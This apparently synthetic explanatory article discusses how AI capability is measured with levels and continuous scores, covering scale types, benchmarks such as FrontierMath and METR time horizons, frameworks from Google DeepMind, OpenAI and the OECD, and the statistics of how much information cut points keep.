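# Levels and continuous scores for tracking AI capability, and how to revise them

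## What kinds of scale are used to track AI capability?

A capability scale is a rule for giving AI systems numbers or grades according to what they can do. AI developers, governments and independent research groups publish many such scales. They use them to compare models and track how fast the field is advancing, and some companies tie safety rules to them. One kind of scale sorts systems into levels, which are a few ordered categories, each described in words. The other kind gives each system a continuous score, a number that can take any value in a range.

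Most continuous scores start from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Evaluators run many models on the same benchmark to compare them. Anyone with a continuous score can turn it into levels by choosing cut points, the values at which one level ends and the next begins. For example, a school might give a B for every mark from 70 to 79. Levels can't be converted back into exact scores, because a B doesn't show which of those marks the student got.

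### Stevens's four types

The usual vocabulary for what a scale's numbers mean comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946). Stevens was a psychologist replying to a British committee that had debated for seven years whether human sensation can be measured, and had made little progress. He proposed that measurement takes several forms, and he classified scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing the facts they represent.

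A nominal scale only labels things. The numbers on football shirts identify the players, and nothing follows from 10 being larger than 7.

An ordinal scale also puts items in order, so one can be described as better than another. Stevens's example is the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, which runs from 1 (softest) to 10 (hardest). A mineral at 6 is harder than one at 5, but the difference in hardness between 5 and 6 need not equal the difference between 6 and 7.

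An interval scale has equal steps, so it can be used to tell whether one improvement is as large as another. The standard example is Celsius temperature, and calendar dates are another. In both, the zero point is set by convention.

A ratio scale has a true zero, which is necessary for "twice as good" to mean anything. Length, weight, duration and counts of objects are all measured on ratio scales.

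The types of scale differ in the conversions they allow. An ordinal scale allows every value x to be replaced by f(x), where f is any increasing function. An interval scale allows only x′ = ax + b, and a ratio scale only x′ = ax, with a positive in both cases. A comparison is meaningful if it stays true under every conversion the scale allows. *Models*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation from the Stanford AIMS Lab, applies this test to AI scores. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of 60 °C and 30 °C. In Fahrenheit those temperatures are 140 and 86, a ratio of about 1.6, so "twice as hot" is no longer true. Equal steps stay equal under the same conversion, since 10, 20 and 30 °C become 50, 68 and 86 °F.

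Averages of levels fail the test. Suppose system A reaches level 3 in both language and vision, while system B reaches level 5 in language and level 1 in vision. Both average 3. But the levels would carry the same information if they were numbered 1, 2, 3, 10 and 50, and then B would average 25.5 while A would still average 3. Any ranking of A against B by average level therefore depends on the choice of numerals.

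Stevens thought that most of the scales psychologists use are ordinal and that, strictly, nobody should take means on them, but he added that doing so often leads to fruitful results, with errors that depend on how unequal the steps are. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson complain that later users of Stevens's typology, including designers of statistical software, have ignored the objections that statisticians raised from the start. That is a fair warning against using the four types to ban arithmetic, but they are still a good way to identify the assumptions behind a claim such as "twice as capable".

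### Where AI scales fall

A score's scale type depends on what the score is used to measure. A model that answers 86 of 100 questions correctly has answered twice as many as a model that answers 43, so the count of correct answers is a ratio scale. As a measure of ability, the same 86% is on an interval scale at best, according to the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter, and only with a fitted statistical model. Without a statistical model, the percentage gives only an order. Length has a ratio scale because two rods can be laid end to end to add their lengths, but nobody can combine the abilities of two models this way.

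The time horizon, a measure from the Berkeley research group METR, can be read in the same two ways. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to each AI agent's successes and failures. The horizon is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, though other success rates can be used. Hours are a ratio scale, so one task can be twice as long as another, but the claim that an agent that completes tasks twice as long is twice as capable needs a further argument.

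The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score, which Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates from many benchmarks. Epoch AI explicitly calls the index linear, meaning that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets them by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The ECI is therefore meant as an interval scale, like Celsius, so it makes no sense to call GPT-5 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

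Elo-type ratings, a method borrowed from chess, score models by how often one beats another in head-to-head comparisons, so a gap in rating corresponds to a chance of winning. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that the chance of winning is a real unit but argues that it can't be converted into any other. For example, going from a 50% to a 73% to an 88% chance of outscoring someone on a maths test does not mean gaining one and then two units of maths ability. The essay also criticises the ECI, which it compares to IQ, because the statistician's assumptions determine the spacing between scores. The steps from 85 to 100 and from 100 to 115 therefore need not represent equal amounts of intelligence.

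The scales with levels mostly avoid this dispute because they are only meant to put systems in order. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI grades systems by their progress toward artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most mental work. OpenAI's scale has five levels, starting with chatbots. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes indicators that compare AI with human ability one domain at a time. Developers' safety levels serve a different purpose, since each level requires the developer to add protections.

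| Scale | Number of steps | Type its makers claim or imply | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI | Six (0 to 5), for narrow and general systems separately | Ordinal | Level 5: better than all people |
| OpenAI's five levels | Five | Ordinal | Level 5: AI able to do the work of an organisation |
| OECD indicators | Five in each of nine domains | Ordinal | Level 5: full human ability in the domain |
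| Developers' safety levels | A few; OpenAI uses High and Critical | Ordinal | Critical at OpenAI; no fixed top in Anthropic's original numbering |
| Benchmark percentage | One more than the number of tasks | Ratio as a count of right answers; ordinal as a measure of ability, unless a fitted model supports more | 100% |
| Elo-type ratings | Continuous | Interval, in winning chances | None |
| ECI | Continuous | Interval | None in theory |
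| Time horizon | Continuous | Ratio, in hours of human work | None in theory; in practice, the longest tasks in the test suite |

An ordinal scale can't show whether progress is speeding up, because its steps may differ in size. A rise of two levels this year after one level last year shows acceleration only if the steps are equal. Judging a rate of progress requires at least an interval scale.

### Would the result repeat, and does it matter?

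Whether to trust a particular number depends on more than the type of scale it is on. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, ask for two properties that educational testers have worried about for a century, reliability and validity. A test is reliable if its results hold steady when someone repeats it with a different sample of questions or under slightly different conditions. It is valid if it measures what its users care about. A test can be reliable without being valid, like a bathroom scale that always reads four kilos too heavy.

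FrontierMath Tier 4 began as 50 research-level mathematics problems that professional mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. A single problem can take experts weeks to solve. Epoch published two as samples and scored models on the other 48, so each problem was worth about two percentage points. In Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4* report on three expensive model settings, GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13%, one problem ahead of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, but Epoch noted that the lead was not statistically significant. With so few problems, a rerun could easily reverse the order of two models with close scores.

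Reliability in the classical sense means that repeated measurements agree as long as the thing measured has not changed. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, points out that this is hard to check for AI systems, because they can change internally in ways that outsiders cannot observe. If one product gets two different scores a month apart, the test may be noisy or the product may have changed.

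A score can lose validity for mundane reasons such as connection errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page gives Grok 4 a score of 2% in July 2025, but adds that connection errors affected 8 of the 48 attempts, most of which Epoch's procedure would mark as wrong. The score therefore partly reflected network problems. A more familiar worry is that the problems were in a model's training data. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 scored problems, so Epoch compared how OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 38% overall, did on those 28 and on the rest. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 25% on the problems OpenAI could see and 55% on those it could not, which is the opposite of the pattern leakage would produce.

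The psychometrician Denny Borsboom, whose account Truong and Koyejo adopt, holds that a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause the differences in scores. An older view treats validity as a matter of degree that grows as evidence accumulates. Under Borsboom's standard, if models have several loosely related abilities but no general one, no single number can validly measure "general capability", however many benchmarks go into it.

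The time horizon has a version of this problem. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that its tasks have been well defined, self-contained and easy to check, while much paid work depends on other people and on goals that change partway through. In November 2026, METR published an update that includes more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). One of these tasks was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Models did better at coding than at work that calls for judgment. A time horizon based on coding tasks may therefore measure coding well but mislead readers who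 take it as a measure of research ability.

### From 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months

A benchmark stops being useful once it is saturated, meaning that the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Tier 4 became saturated quickly. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that the best score was about 5% when the benchmark launched in July 2025 and that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement rounds this to 98%. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

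The scores at the two ends of this rise come from slightly different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) corrected 12 problems and dropped 7 in June 2026, which left 43. The 2025 score of about 5% represents two or three correct answers on the original set. Even if all 19 faulty problems had been impossible in 2025, three correct answers out of the remaining thirty or so would have been about 10%. Nearly all of the rise must therefore have other causes, mainly better models. Epoch also gave models ten times as many tokens to work with from November 2025, which probably helped.

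How fast this progress was depends heavily on the scale. Astra solved about twenty times the share of problems that the best model had solved fourteen months earlier. That ratio is correct for the number of problems solved, but it has no clear meaning as a measure of mathematical ability, because the percentage doesn't show how much harder the last ten problems were than the first ten.

Suppose Epoch had reported five levels of twenty percentage points each. The July 2025 leader, GPT-5 Pro (13%) and Gemini 3 Pro (19%) would all be in level 1, GPT-5.4 Pro (38%) would be in level 2, and Astra would be in level 5. The percentages show a steep climb with warning signs well before Astra, but someone following only the levels would have seen no change while scores more than tripled, then a rise of one level, then a jump from level 2 to level 5.

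Percentages become a coarse scale once a benchmark is nearly saturated. If Epoch again kept two problems back as public samples, Astra's 97.6% is 40 right answers out of 41, and the next model can improve on it by only one problem. A model slightly better than Astra and one far better would get the same score.

A scale without a formal maximum can run into the same difficulty more gradually. METR's January 2026 test suite had 228 tasks, only 31 of which would take a person eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval that Lee gives as 5 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the suite had few tasks beyond the model's reach, so it could not put an upper bound on the estimate. By May, METR was calling any estimate above 16 hours unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks,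 which gives the suite some room to measure stronger models but raises the problem of how to compare new estimates with old ones.

Anyone who maintains a scale of AI capability has to decide how fine it should be. They will also have to revise it, and they need a way to do so that keeps earlier results comparable with later ones.

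## How do scales with five to ten levels define their steps?

Some scales define their steps by how a system compares with people, and others by the kind of work it can do. The choice affects how easily two readers of the same scale will agree on a system's level.

### Ten levels of automation

The best-known ten-step scale covers automation in general. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at MIT, published it in 1978 in a study of how people could control undersea robots. At level 1 a person does everything. At level 2 a computer offers a full set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects in time. At level 7 it acts and then always informs the person. At level 8 it informs the person afterwards only if asked, and at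 level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

The steps are easy to tell apart, but they differ in different ways along the scale. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the system offers, those around 5 and 6 in who has the power to start or stop an action, and levels 7 to 9 in what the person finds out afterwards. The scale also works best if a system has only one level. A car that brakes by itself in an emergency but leaves the steering to the driver is at about level 7 for braking and level 1 for steering, so no single level describes it. In 2000 Sheridan, with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, proposed grading four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

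In 2012 a task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended that the military stop using such levels. It argued that they draw attention to the computer, when results depend on how people and computers share the work. The best way to share it can also change between phases of a mission, so a fixed level does little to help engineers design a system.

### Percentiles of skilled adults

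Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI rate a system's capabilities by performance and generality (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023, *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*). Performance is how well the system does a task compared with people, and generality is how wide a range of tasks it can do. Generality has only two values, narrow and general.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples in 2023 | General examples in 2023 |
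|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4: Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
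| 5: Superhuman | Better than all people | AlphaFold | None |

Morris and colleagues wrote a second, separate set of six levels for how much freedom people give a system, from "No AI" to "AI as an Agent". They criticise Sheridan's scale and its successors, much as the Defense Science Board did, for describing automation by how much control the designer hands to the computer. They argue that a more capable system makes more kinds of cooperation possible, but people may still choose a low level of autonomy. For example, a teacher may want students to write without AI.

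The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so Morris and colleagues would compare a system's English writing only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 they judged that ChatGPT and its rivals were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics, which made them level 1 overall.

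Even the people who choose a comparison group can lose track of it. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert (level 3) because its pictures are better than most people can draw. But level 3 means the 90th percentile of *skilled* adults, and most people can't draw well. Comparing DALL-E 2 with professional illustrators might have led to a lower rating. They add that it may be only Competent in practice, because most users can't write the prompts that produce its best images.

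Percentiles also make the steps unequal. If a skill follows a bell curve among the adults who have it, the step from the 50th to the 90th percentile is about 1.3 standard deviations, and the step from the 90th to the 99th is about 1.0. The size of the last step, from the 99th percentile (level 4) to the best performer (level 5), depends on how many people have the skill. The best of a thousand people is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above average, which makes the last step about 0.9. The best of a million is typically about 4.9 above average, which makes it about 2.5.

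A bigger gap in the scale is that Morris and colleagues don't settle which tasks count towards generality or what share of them a system must pass. Their definition says only "most", though they expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since people aren't consistent across all tasks either. The required share matters a great deal for a system with uneven abilities. Suppose system A performs at level 4 on six tasks out of ten and at level 1 on the other four, while system B performs at level 2 on all ten. If a system has to reach a level on more than half of the tasks, A is at level 4 and B is at level 2. If it has to do so on nine of the ten, A drops to level 1 and B stays at level 2.

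Grading breadth as well is one way to ease this problem. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected in 2025 that Morris and colleagues treat generality as all or nothing. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed five levels of generality, based on the range of tasks a system has mastered.

Google DeepMind has since supplemented its scale with a plan for testing. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide general intelligence into ten faculties, such as memory, attention and social cognition. They propose giving AI systems and a large sample of people the same tasks under the same conditions, then reporting the percentage of people each system beats on each faculty. The resulting profile would show, for example, that a system has a superb memory but poor social skills.

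The two schemes compare systems with different people, though. Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, whereas Morris and colleagues use adults who have the particular skill. Beating 90% of the first group at mathematics is much easier than beating 90% of mathematicians, so percentiles under the two schemes aren't interchangeable. In a footnote, Burnell and colleagues say they considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample on every faculty, but they note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. That is also a problem for level 5 of Morris and colleagues' scale, which requires a system to beat the best person alive.

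The plan has mostly not been carried out yet. Burnell and colleagues illustrate it with three hypothetical systems, and they find large gaps in the existing tests for attention, learning, metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking) and social cognition.

### From chatbots to organisations

OpenAI defines its five levels by the kind of work an AI system can do. Chatbots at level 1 can hold a conversation. "Reasoners" at level 2 can solve basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate but no access to tools. Agents at level 3 can act on a user's behalf for several days, innovators at level 4 can help people invent things, and AI at level 5 can do the work of an organisation. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had shown these levels to its staff and told them it was at level 1 and close to level 2.

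The names are easy to remember, but the reported descriptions include no tests or required success rates. The order is also partly a guess about how the technology will develop. A system could reach level 3 without passing level 2 if it could run routine office errands for days but couldn't solve hard problems.

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, complains that companies' ladders of this kind describe progress without giving a way to measure it. He instead scores ten properties separately, including planning and memory, and sets numerical conditions for each level. He combines the ten scores with a weighted geometric mean, which low scores pull down more than they would an ordinary average. With equal weights, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.3 rather than 0.5. Chojecki has illustrated the scale only with synthetic experiments, so it is hard to say how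 well it would work on real systems.

### Nine abilities, five levels each

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, released in beta on 3 June 2025, rate AI on nine separate scales and don't give it an overall level. On every scale, level 1 stands for problems that AI has already solved and level 5 for full human ability. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and testing experts helped develop the scales, and another 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024.

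The language scale, for example, defines its levels by six things: the meaning a system can handle, the forms of language it can use (such as speech and text), the number of languages it can use, and its abilities to draw on knowledge, to reason and to learn. All six are supposed to improve from one level to the next.

- At level 1, a system matches keywords in written text in one language. It has no knowledge of the world and follows rules that people wrote. Keyword web search is the typical task.
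- At level 2, it produces grammatical language, handles two forms of language in the best-documented languages and can do basic problem solving.
- At level 3, it reliably gets meanings right, handles most forms of language and shows some logic and social reasoning. Its developers improve it by further training. Typical tasks include scoring essays.
- At level 4, it interprets context, has knowledge on the scale of the whole web and copes with some languages for which little data exists. It also learns continuously, so that developers can release major versions without significant changes to its architecture.
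- At level 5, it captures style, tone and humour, learns any language on the fly from small amounts of data, and keeps learning throughout its life.

The language scale's rating of AI is based on a sample of half of the roughly 40 types of task into which researchers usually divide language processing, such as translation and question answering, with one or more major benchmarks for each. The OECD places the most advanced language models at roughly level 3. These models had wide knowledge but struggled with reasoning, subtle nuances and learning after training. Apple's Siri was rated at the low end of level 2.

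Few of the other scales had as many tests. Where tests were missing, the experts used competitions, studies of individual systems and their own judgment.

| Ability | Rating at release | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Benchmarks from half of the 40 or so task types |
| Social interaction | 2 | Studies of well-known systems, including ChatGPT 4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO |
| Problem solving | 2 for planning software; language models split between 3 and 1 | AI benchmarks, human tests and example systems |
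| Creativity | 3 | Example systems |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 to 3 | Three benchmarks, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Analysis of how systems are designed |
| Vision | 3 | 120 applications, a literature review, a survey of computer scientists and ChatGPT 4o's own answers |
| Manipulation | 2 | 11 benchmark tasks, none of which fully covers level 4 or 5 |
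| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Literature, workshops and interviews |

The OECD settled these ratings in November 2024, seven months before it published them. It planned to work out an updating method during 2025 and make the first update at the start of 2026. Staff would follow new results on the benchmarks linked to each scale and look for new benchmarks. They would then draft statements about AI's current level for outside experts to check. A monthly survey of a standing panel of experts would cover abilities that public benchmarks don't test. The OECD said it would release the first full version of the indicators once it had feedback and a systematic updating protocol.

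New ratings have been slow to appear. The OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, posted on a European Commission forum, lists keeping the indicators up to date as one of two priorities for 2026. In June 2026, the project's page, the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, mentioned no new ratings. It did present a new use for the scales, an index of the gap between what AI can do and what each occupation requires, which is described in *The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026). Anyone who quotes one of the beta ratings should give its date, since a rating from 2024 is weak evidence of what AI can do in late 2026.

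### What words can do that scores can't

Describing levels in words helps readers who don't follow AI research. On the OECD's manipulation scale, a robot at level 1 can move boxes of cereal in a warehouse and one at level 2 can put toy blocks in a container. Level 3 includes laying a table, level 4 unloading a dishwasher and level 5 helping someone get dressed. A minister who has never heard of a robotics benchmark can understand a rating of 2 from these examples, but would learn very little from a score of 61% on a manipulation benchmark.

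Experts can also use evidence that doesn't fit into any score, such as a benchmark average. They based the rating for knowledge, learning and memory on how systems are built and what their design allows them to store and learn.

A verbal scale can describe a level long before any system reaches it or anyone knows how to test for it. A benchmark stops at its hardest question, but a verbal scale for robots can include dressing a person even while robots are still moving blocks. The OECD plans to use these untested levels to guide the development of new tests, starting in 2027. It also argues that human abilities hardly change (people will find it about as hard to lay a table in 2035 as they do now), so scales based on them will stay stable whatever happens to the benchmarks.

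### Uneven systems and divided raters

The OECD has separate scales for language and social interaction, so it can report that a system is strong at one and weak at the other. But each scale combines several properties, and a single rating doesn't show which of them a system is better or worse at. For example, ChatGPT 4o and AIBO were both at level 2 for social interaction. ChatGPT had a strong social memory but no body and no sense of identity, while AIBO had a body and a basic identity but was worse at solving social problems.

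Language models fit the problem-solving scale even less well. They could take problems stated in everyday language, a level 3 ability, but the OECD's experts put them closer to level 1 for the kinds of problem they could handle. Averaging the two gives level 2, which doesn't accurately describe either ability.

The OECD replies that its ratings describe AI as a whole, not individual products. Each rating is the highest level at which AI performs robustly, though any one system may lack some parts of the ability. This rule is reasonable for tracking a field but less useful for deciding whether to buy a particular system, and it leaves the experts to decide what counts as robust. In vision, for example, half of the 120 applications were at level 2 and only three were at level 4. The experts chose level 3, but a rater judging by typical products would have chosen 2, and one judging by the best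 products would have chosen 4.

Raters can also disagree about the descriptions. The metacognition scale illustrates level 1 with a robot that must estimate how long it will take to make a cold leek soup for lactose-intolerant guests, including whether it can adapt the recipe, and level 5 with an assistant that must find a file named something like "eclipse" and email it to Jason. Many people would rank the soup task above the file task. The wording of level 5 is much more demanding than its example, and includes overlapping long-term tasks and decisions about when to delegate or give up. A rater who goes by the example could easily give a higher level than one who goes by the wording.

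Even within one scale, the experts' assessments can conflict. The creativity chapter says that recent models produce surprising output, which is the mark of level 3, but also that most generative systems struggle to do so.

The OECD acknowledges some of these problems and wants to manage the overlap between scales. It also wants to make the human comparison more consistent, because some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. The OECD is modelling its planned survey on a University of Chicago panel that publishes economists' individual answers. If the OECD does the same, readers will be able to see how much the raters disagree.

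### Where does GPT-6 Astra belong?

GPT-6 Astra, which saturated FrontierMath Tier 4, is a good test of these scales because its mathematics is so strong.

On the Levels of AGI scale, Astra's mathematics alone looks like level 4 or 5, because few mathematicians could solve nearly all of the FrontierMath problems. That is a guess, since a percentile would require a sample of mathematicians to attempt the same problems under the same conditions. Astra's level as a general system is much harder to settle. It might be Expert or better if "most" tasks means just over half, but Competent or even Emerging if it means closer to all and the list includes tasks that models do badly. Morris and colleagues also expect a general system to learn new skills. Burnell and colleagues point out that many current systems learn only during training or within a single session. Neither paper settles whether a skill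 lost by the next conversation should count towards a level.

On OpenAI's scale, Astra is surely past level 2. Whether it reaches level 3 depends on how often an agent has to succeed. An assistant that only meets METR's usual 50% threshold is an agent in one sense, but it fails half of its long assignments, which makes it frustrating to use. Level 4 is equally unclear. The FrontierMath problems had known answers, so solving them isn't invention, but the description only requires AI that *helps* with invention, and software has done that for decades. Designing new AI evaluations is closer to real innovation. Models produced nothing useful on that METR task, but one kind of failure can't rule out level 4 when the description doesn't say what a system must invent.

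On the OECD's problem-solving scale, a higher level doesn't always mean harder problems. Level 2 covers problems in mathematics stated in the conventional terms of the field, and level 3 covers problems stated in everyday language, such as school word problems. A research problem in technical notation is therefore evidence for level 2, however difficult it is, so Astra's record on FrontierMath barely helps to place it on the scale. Level 4 includes everyday common sense, some professional problems in law and medicine, rapport with users and learning from past experience. A rater could easily decide that a system meets some of these criteria and not others, and the scale has no rule for that case.

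On the language scale, Astra should be at level 3 or above, but level 4 includes the condition that major versions are released without significant changes to the architecture. This condition concerns how a company builds its models. Morris and colleagues deliberately left such facts out of their levels and graded only what a system can do. Developers often don't disclose how their systems work, so even if Astra used language perfectly, an outside rater could be unable to tell whether it meets the description of level 4.

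## What is lost when capability is cut into levels?

Long before anyone graded AI, statisticians worked out what is lost when a measurement is cut into levels, because doctors and social scientists also sort people into groups. The loss depends on where the cut points are, how fast systems improve and how precisely anyone can measure them.

### Five levels can keep 92% of the information

Cox (1957) asked how to condense measurements into a few groups while keeping as much information as possible, and gave recommendations for quantities that follow a bell curve. One way to measure the information kept is to replace each system's score with its group's average and calculate what share of the original variance (the average squared distance from the mean) remains.

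With two groups, the best cut point is the mean. On a bell curve, the upper half averages 0.798 standard deviations above the mean and the lower half 0.798 below it. Replacing each score with its group's average reduces the variance from 1 to 0.798², or about 0.64, so sorting systems into "above average" and "below average" keeps about 64% of the information.

With more groups, a computer usually has to find the best cut points. *High Precision Numerical Computation of Principal Points For Univariate Distributions* (Chakraborty, Roychowdhury and Sifuentes, 2018) calculates the squared error that remains for up to 16 groups. The middle column below shows 1 minus that error. The last column, calculated from the same cut points, shows the chance that two systems picked at random share a level.

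| Levels | Information kept | Pairs of systems that share a level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 50% |
| 3 | 81% | 36% |
| 4 | 88% | 28% |
| 5 | 92% | 23% |
| 10 | 98% | 12% |

With the best five levels, the middle one holds about 30% of the systems and each end level about 11%. Five levels with 20% of the systems in each would keep 90%, so the exact cut points matter little as long as they are spread sensibly across the range.

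Levels appear to lose almost no information by these figures, but the last column shows that a five-level scale leaves nearly a quarter of all pairs tied. Most of these pairs have similar scores, which is why the ties barely affect the variance. They are also often the pairs that people care about most. A leading model is easy to tell from one that is four years old without a scale, but a company choosing between the leading models of three developers does need help.

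### Crowded levels and old cut points

The percentages in the table describe all the systems on the scale, from weakest to strongest. If the three leading models are all at level 5, the levels show no difference between them.

A cut point may happen to run through a cluster of similar models, because whoever set it years earlier couldn't have known where the cluster would be. If scores within the cluster follow a bell curve and the cut is exactly in the middle, the two levels keep 64% of the variance within the cluster. They keep 44% if the cut is one standard deviation off centre, and only 13% if it is two.

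Cut points also become less informative as models improve. If five levels are set as well as possible for today's systems, and the whole field then improves by one standard deviation while its spread stays the same, the levels keep 84% of the information instead of 92%. After two standard deviations they keep 56%, and after three they keep 20%, because by then 96% of systems are at the top level.

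The choice of cut points can change a study's conclusion. Turner, Dobson and Pocock (2010), in *Categorisation of continuous risk factors in epidemiological publications*, reviewed 58 medical papers about a continuous risk factor and found that 50 had sorted it into groups, usually three to five and rarely with an explanation. One paper compared rates of allergic disorders in four groups exposed to different amounts of formaldehyde. From lowest to highest exposure, the rates were 5.0%, 5.0%, 5.7% and 10.0%, and the upward trend was not statistically significant. When the researchers merged the three lower groups and compared them with the top one, the difference was significant.

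An AI developer who picked cut points after seeing the results could make a modest improvement look like a new level, or hide a large one. Turner and colleagues recommend that researchers choose their groups before they analyse the data, which is also good advice for anyone who designs a capability scale.

### Months with no news

If a level is w points wide and the best score rises by r points a year, the best model enters a new level every w/r years. Epoch AI has put the recent rise in the best ECI score at about 15 points a year. At that rate, the best model would take a little over six months to cross an eight-point level. It would take 16 months to cross a 20-point level, which is the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

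Suppose progress stops the day after the best model reaches a new level. With eight-point levels, the next one wouldn't be due for six months, so a reader who sees only the levels would have no reason to suspect anything until then. Even after that, a single late level could be bad luck. A reader who sees the scores would notice after a few releases with no improvement. If progress doubled in speed instead, the levels would show no sign of it until the next one arrived, after about three months.

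Continuous scores also have delays. METR typically needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model, and it skips some models. In May 2026, its list of recent models without a time horizon included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3. But it had added time horizons for new models on six dates since the start of February, and each addition showed how far the model was from its predecessors.

Narrower levels would shorten the wait, with two-point ECI levels changing about every seven weeks. But scores also move by chance, and if levels are narrower than the typical error, a model could go up or down a level without any change in what it can do.

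### How many levels can a test tell apart?

Educational testers have a formula for this. Wright and Masters (2002), in *Number of Person or Item Strata*, start from the separation index G, which is the true spread of ability divided by the typical measurement error. The true spread is a standard deviation with the effect of error taken out:

true spread² = observed spread² − error²

Wright and Masters then count how many clearly distinct levels, or "strata", fit into the range of ability. If two test-takers' scores each have an error of one unit, their difference has an error of √2 units. To be significant at the usual 5% threshold, the difference must be at least 1.96 × √2 = 2.77 units. They round this up to 3, so they place the centres of neighbouring levels three errors apart.

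They take the range of ability to be four true standard deviations wide, which covers over 95% of a bell curve. That is 4G errors. They place the centres of the lowest and highest levels one error inside the ends, so the distance between those two centres is 4G − 2 errors. Steps of three errors divide it into (4G − 2)/3 gaps, and the number of levels is one more than the number of gaps:

H = (4G − 2)/3 + 1 = (4G + 1)/3

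Testers more often report reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences. Linacre (2013), in *Reliability, Separation and Strata*, warns that reliability is hard to interpret above 0.9, because large improvements in a test then raise it only slightly. Converting reliability with G = √(reliability / (1 − reliability)) makes those improvements visible.

| Reliability | G | Distinct levels (H) |
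|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 3 | 4.3 |
| 0.95 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| 0.98 | 7 | 9.7 |

A reliability of 0.90, which most testers would be pleased with, supports about four levels. Ten levels need a reliability of about 0.98, which means shrinking the error to about two-fifths of its original size. Since error usually falls with the square root of the number of tasks, the test would need nearly six times as many tasks of the same kind.

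Many respectable tests support fewer levels than people might expect. EUROCONTROL's *Rasch (1PL) item response theory* (2026) describes a language test that more than 16,000 pilots and air traffic controllers have taken. The reliability of its versions ranges from 0.71 to 0.77, which is enough to distinguish 2.4 to 2.8 levels. That is sufficient for the test's purpose of deciding who passes. EUROCONTROL adds that the test is least precise for the strongest candidates, because most of the questions are easy for the typical candidate.

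AI test suites have the same weakness, and it is worse because the tasks are easiest for the models that get the most attention. Reporting one average error for the whole scale would make the scores of leading models look more precise than they are.

The number of levels a test can separate also depends on which models are tested. If the leading models vary half as much as the whole field, a test with G = 3 for the field has at most G = 1.5 for the leading models, and can separate them into about two levels rather than four. A developer who claims that a benchmark can separate five levels should therefore say which models the claim covers.

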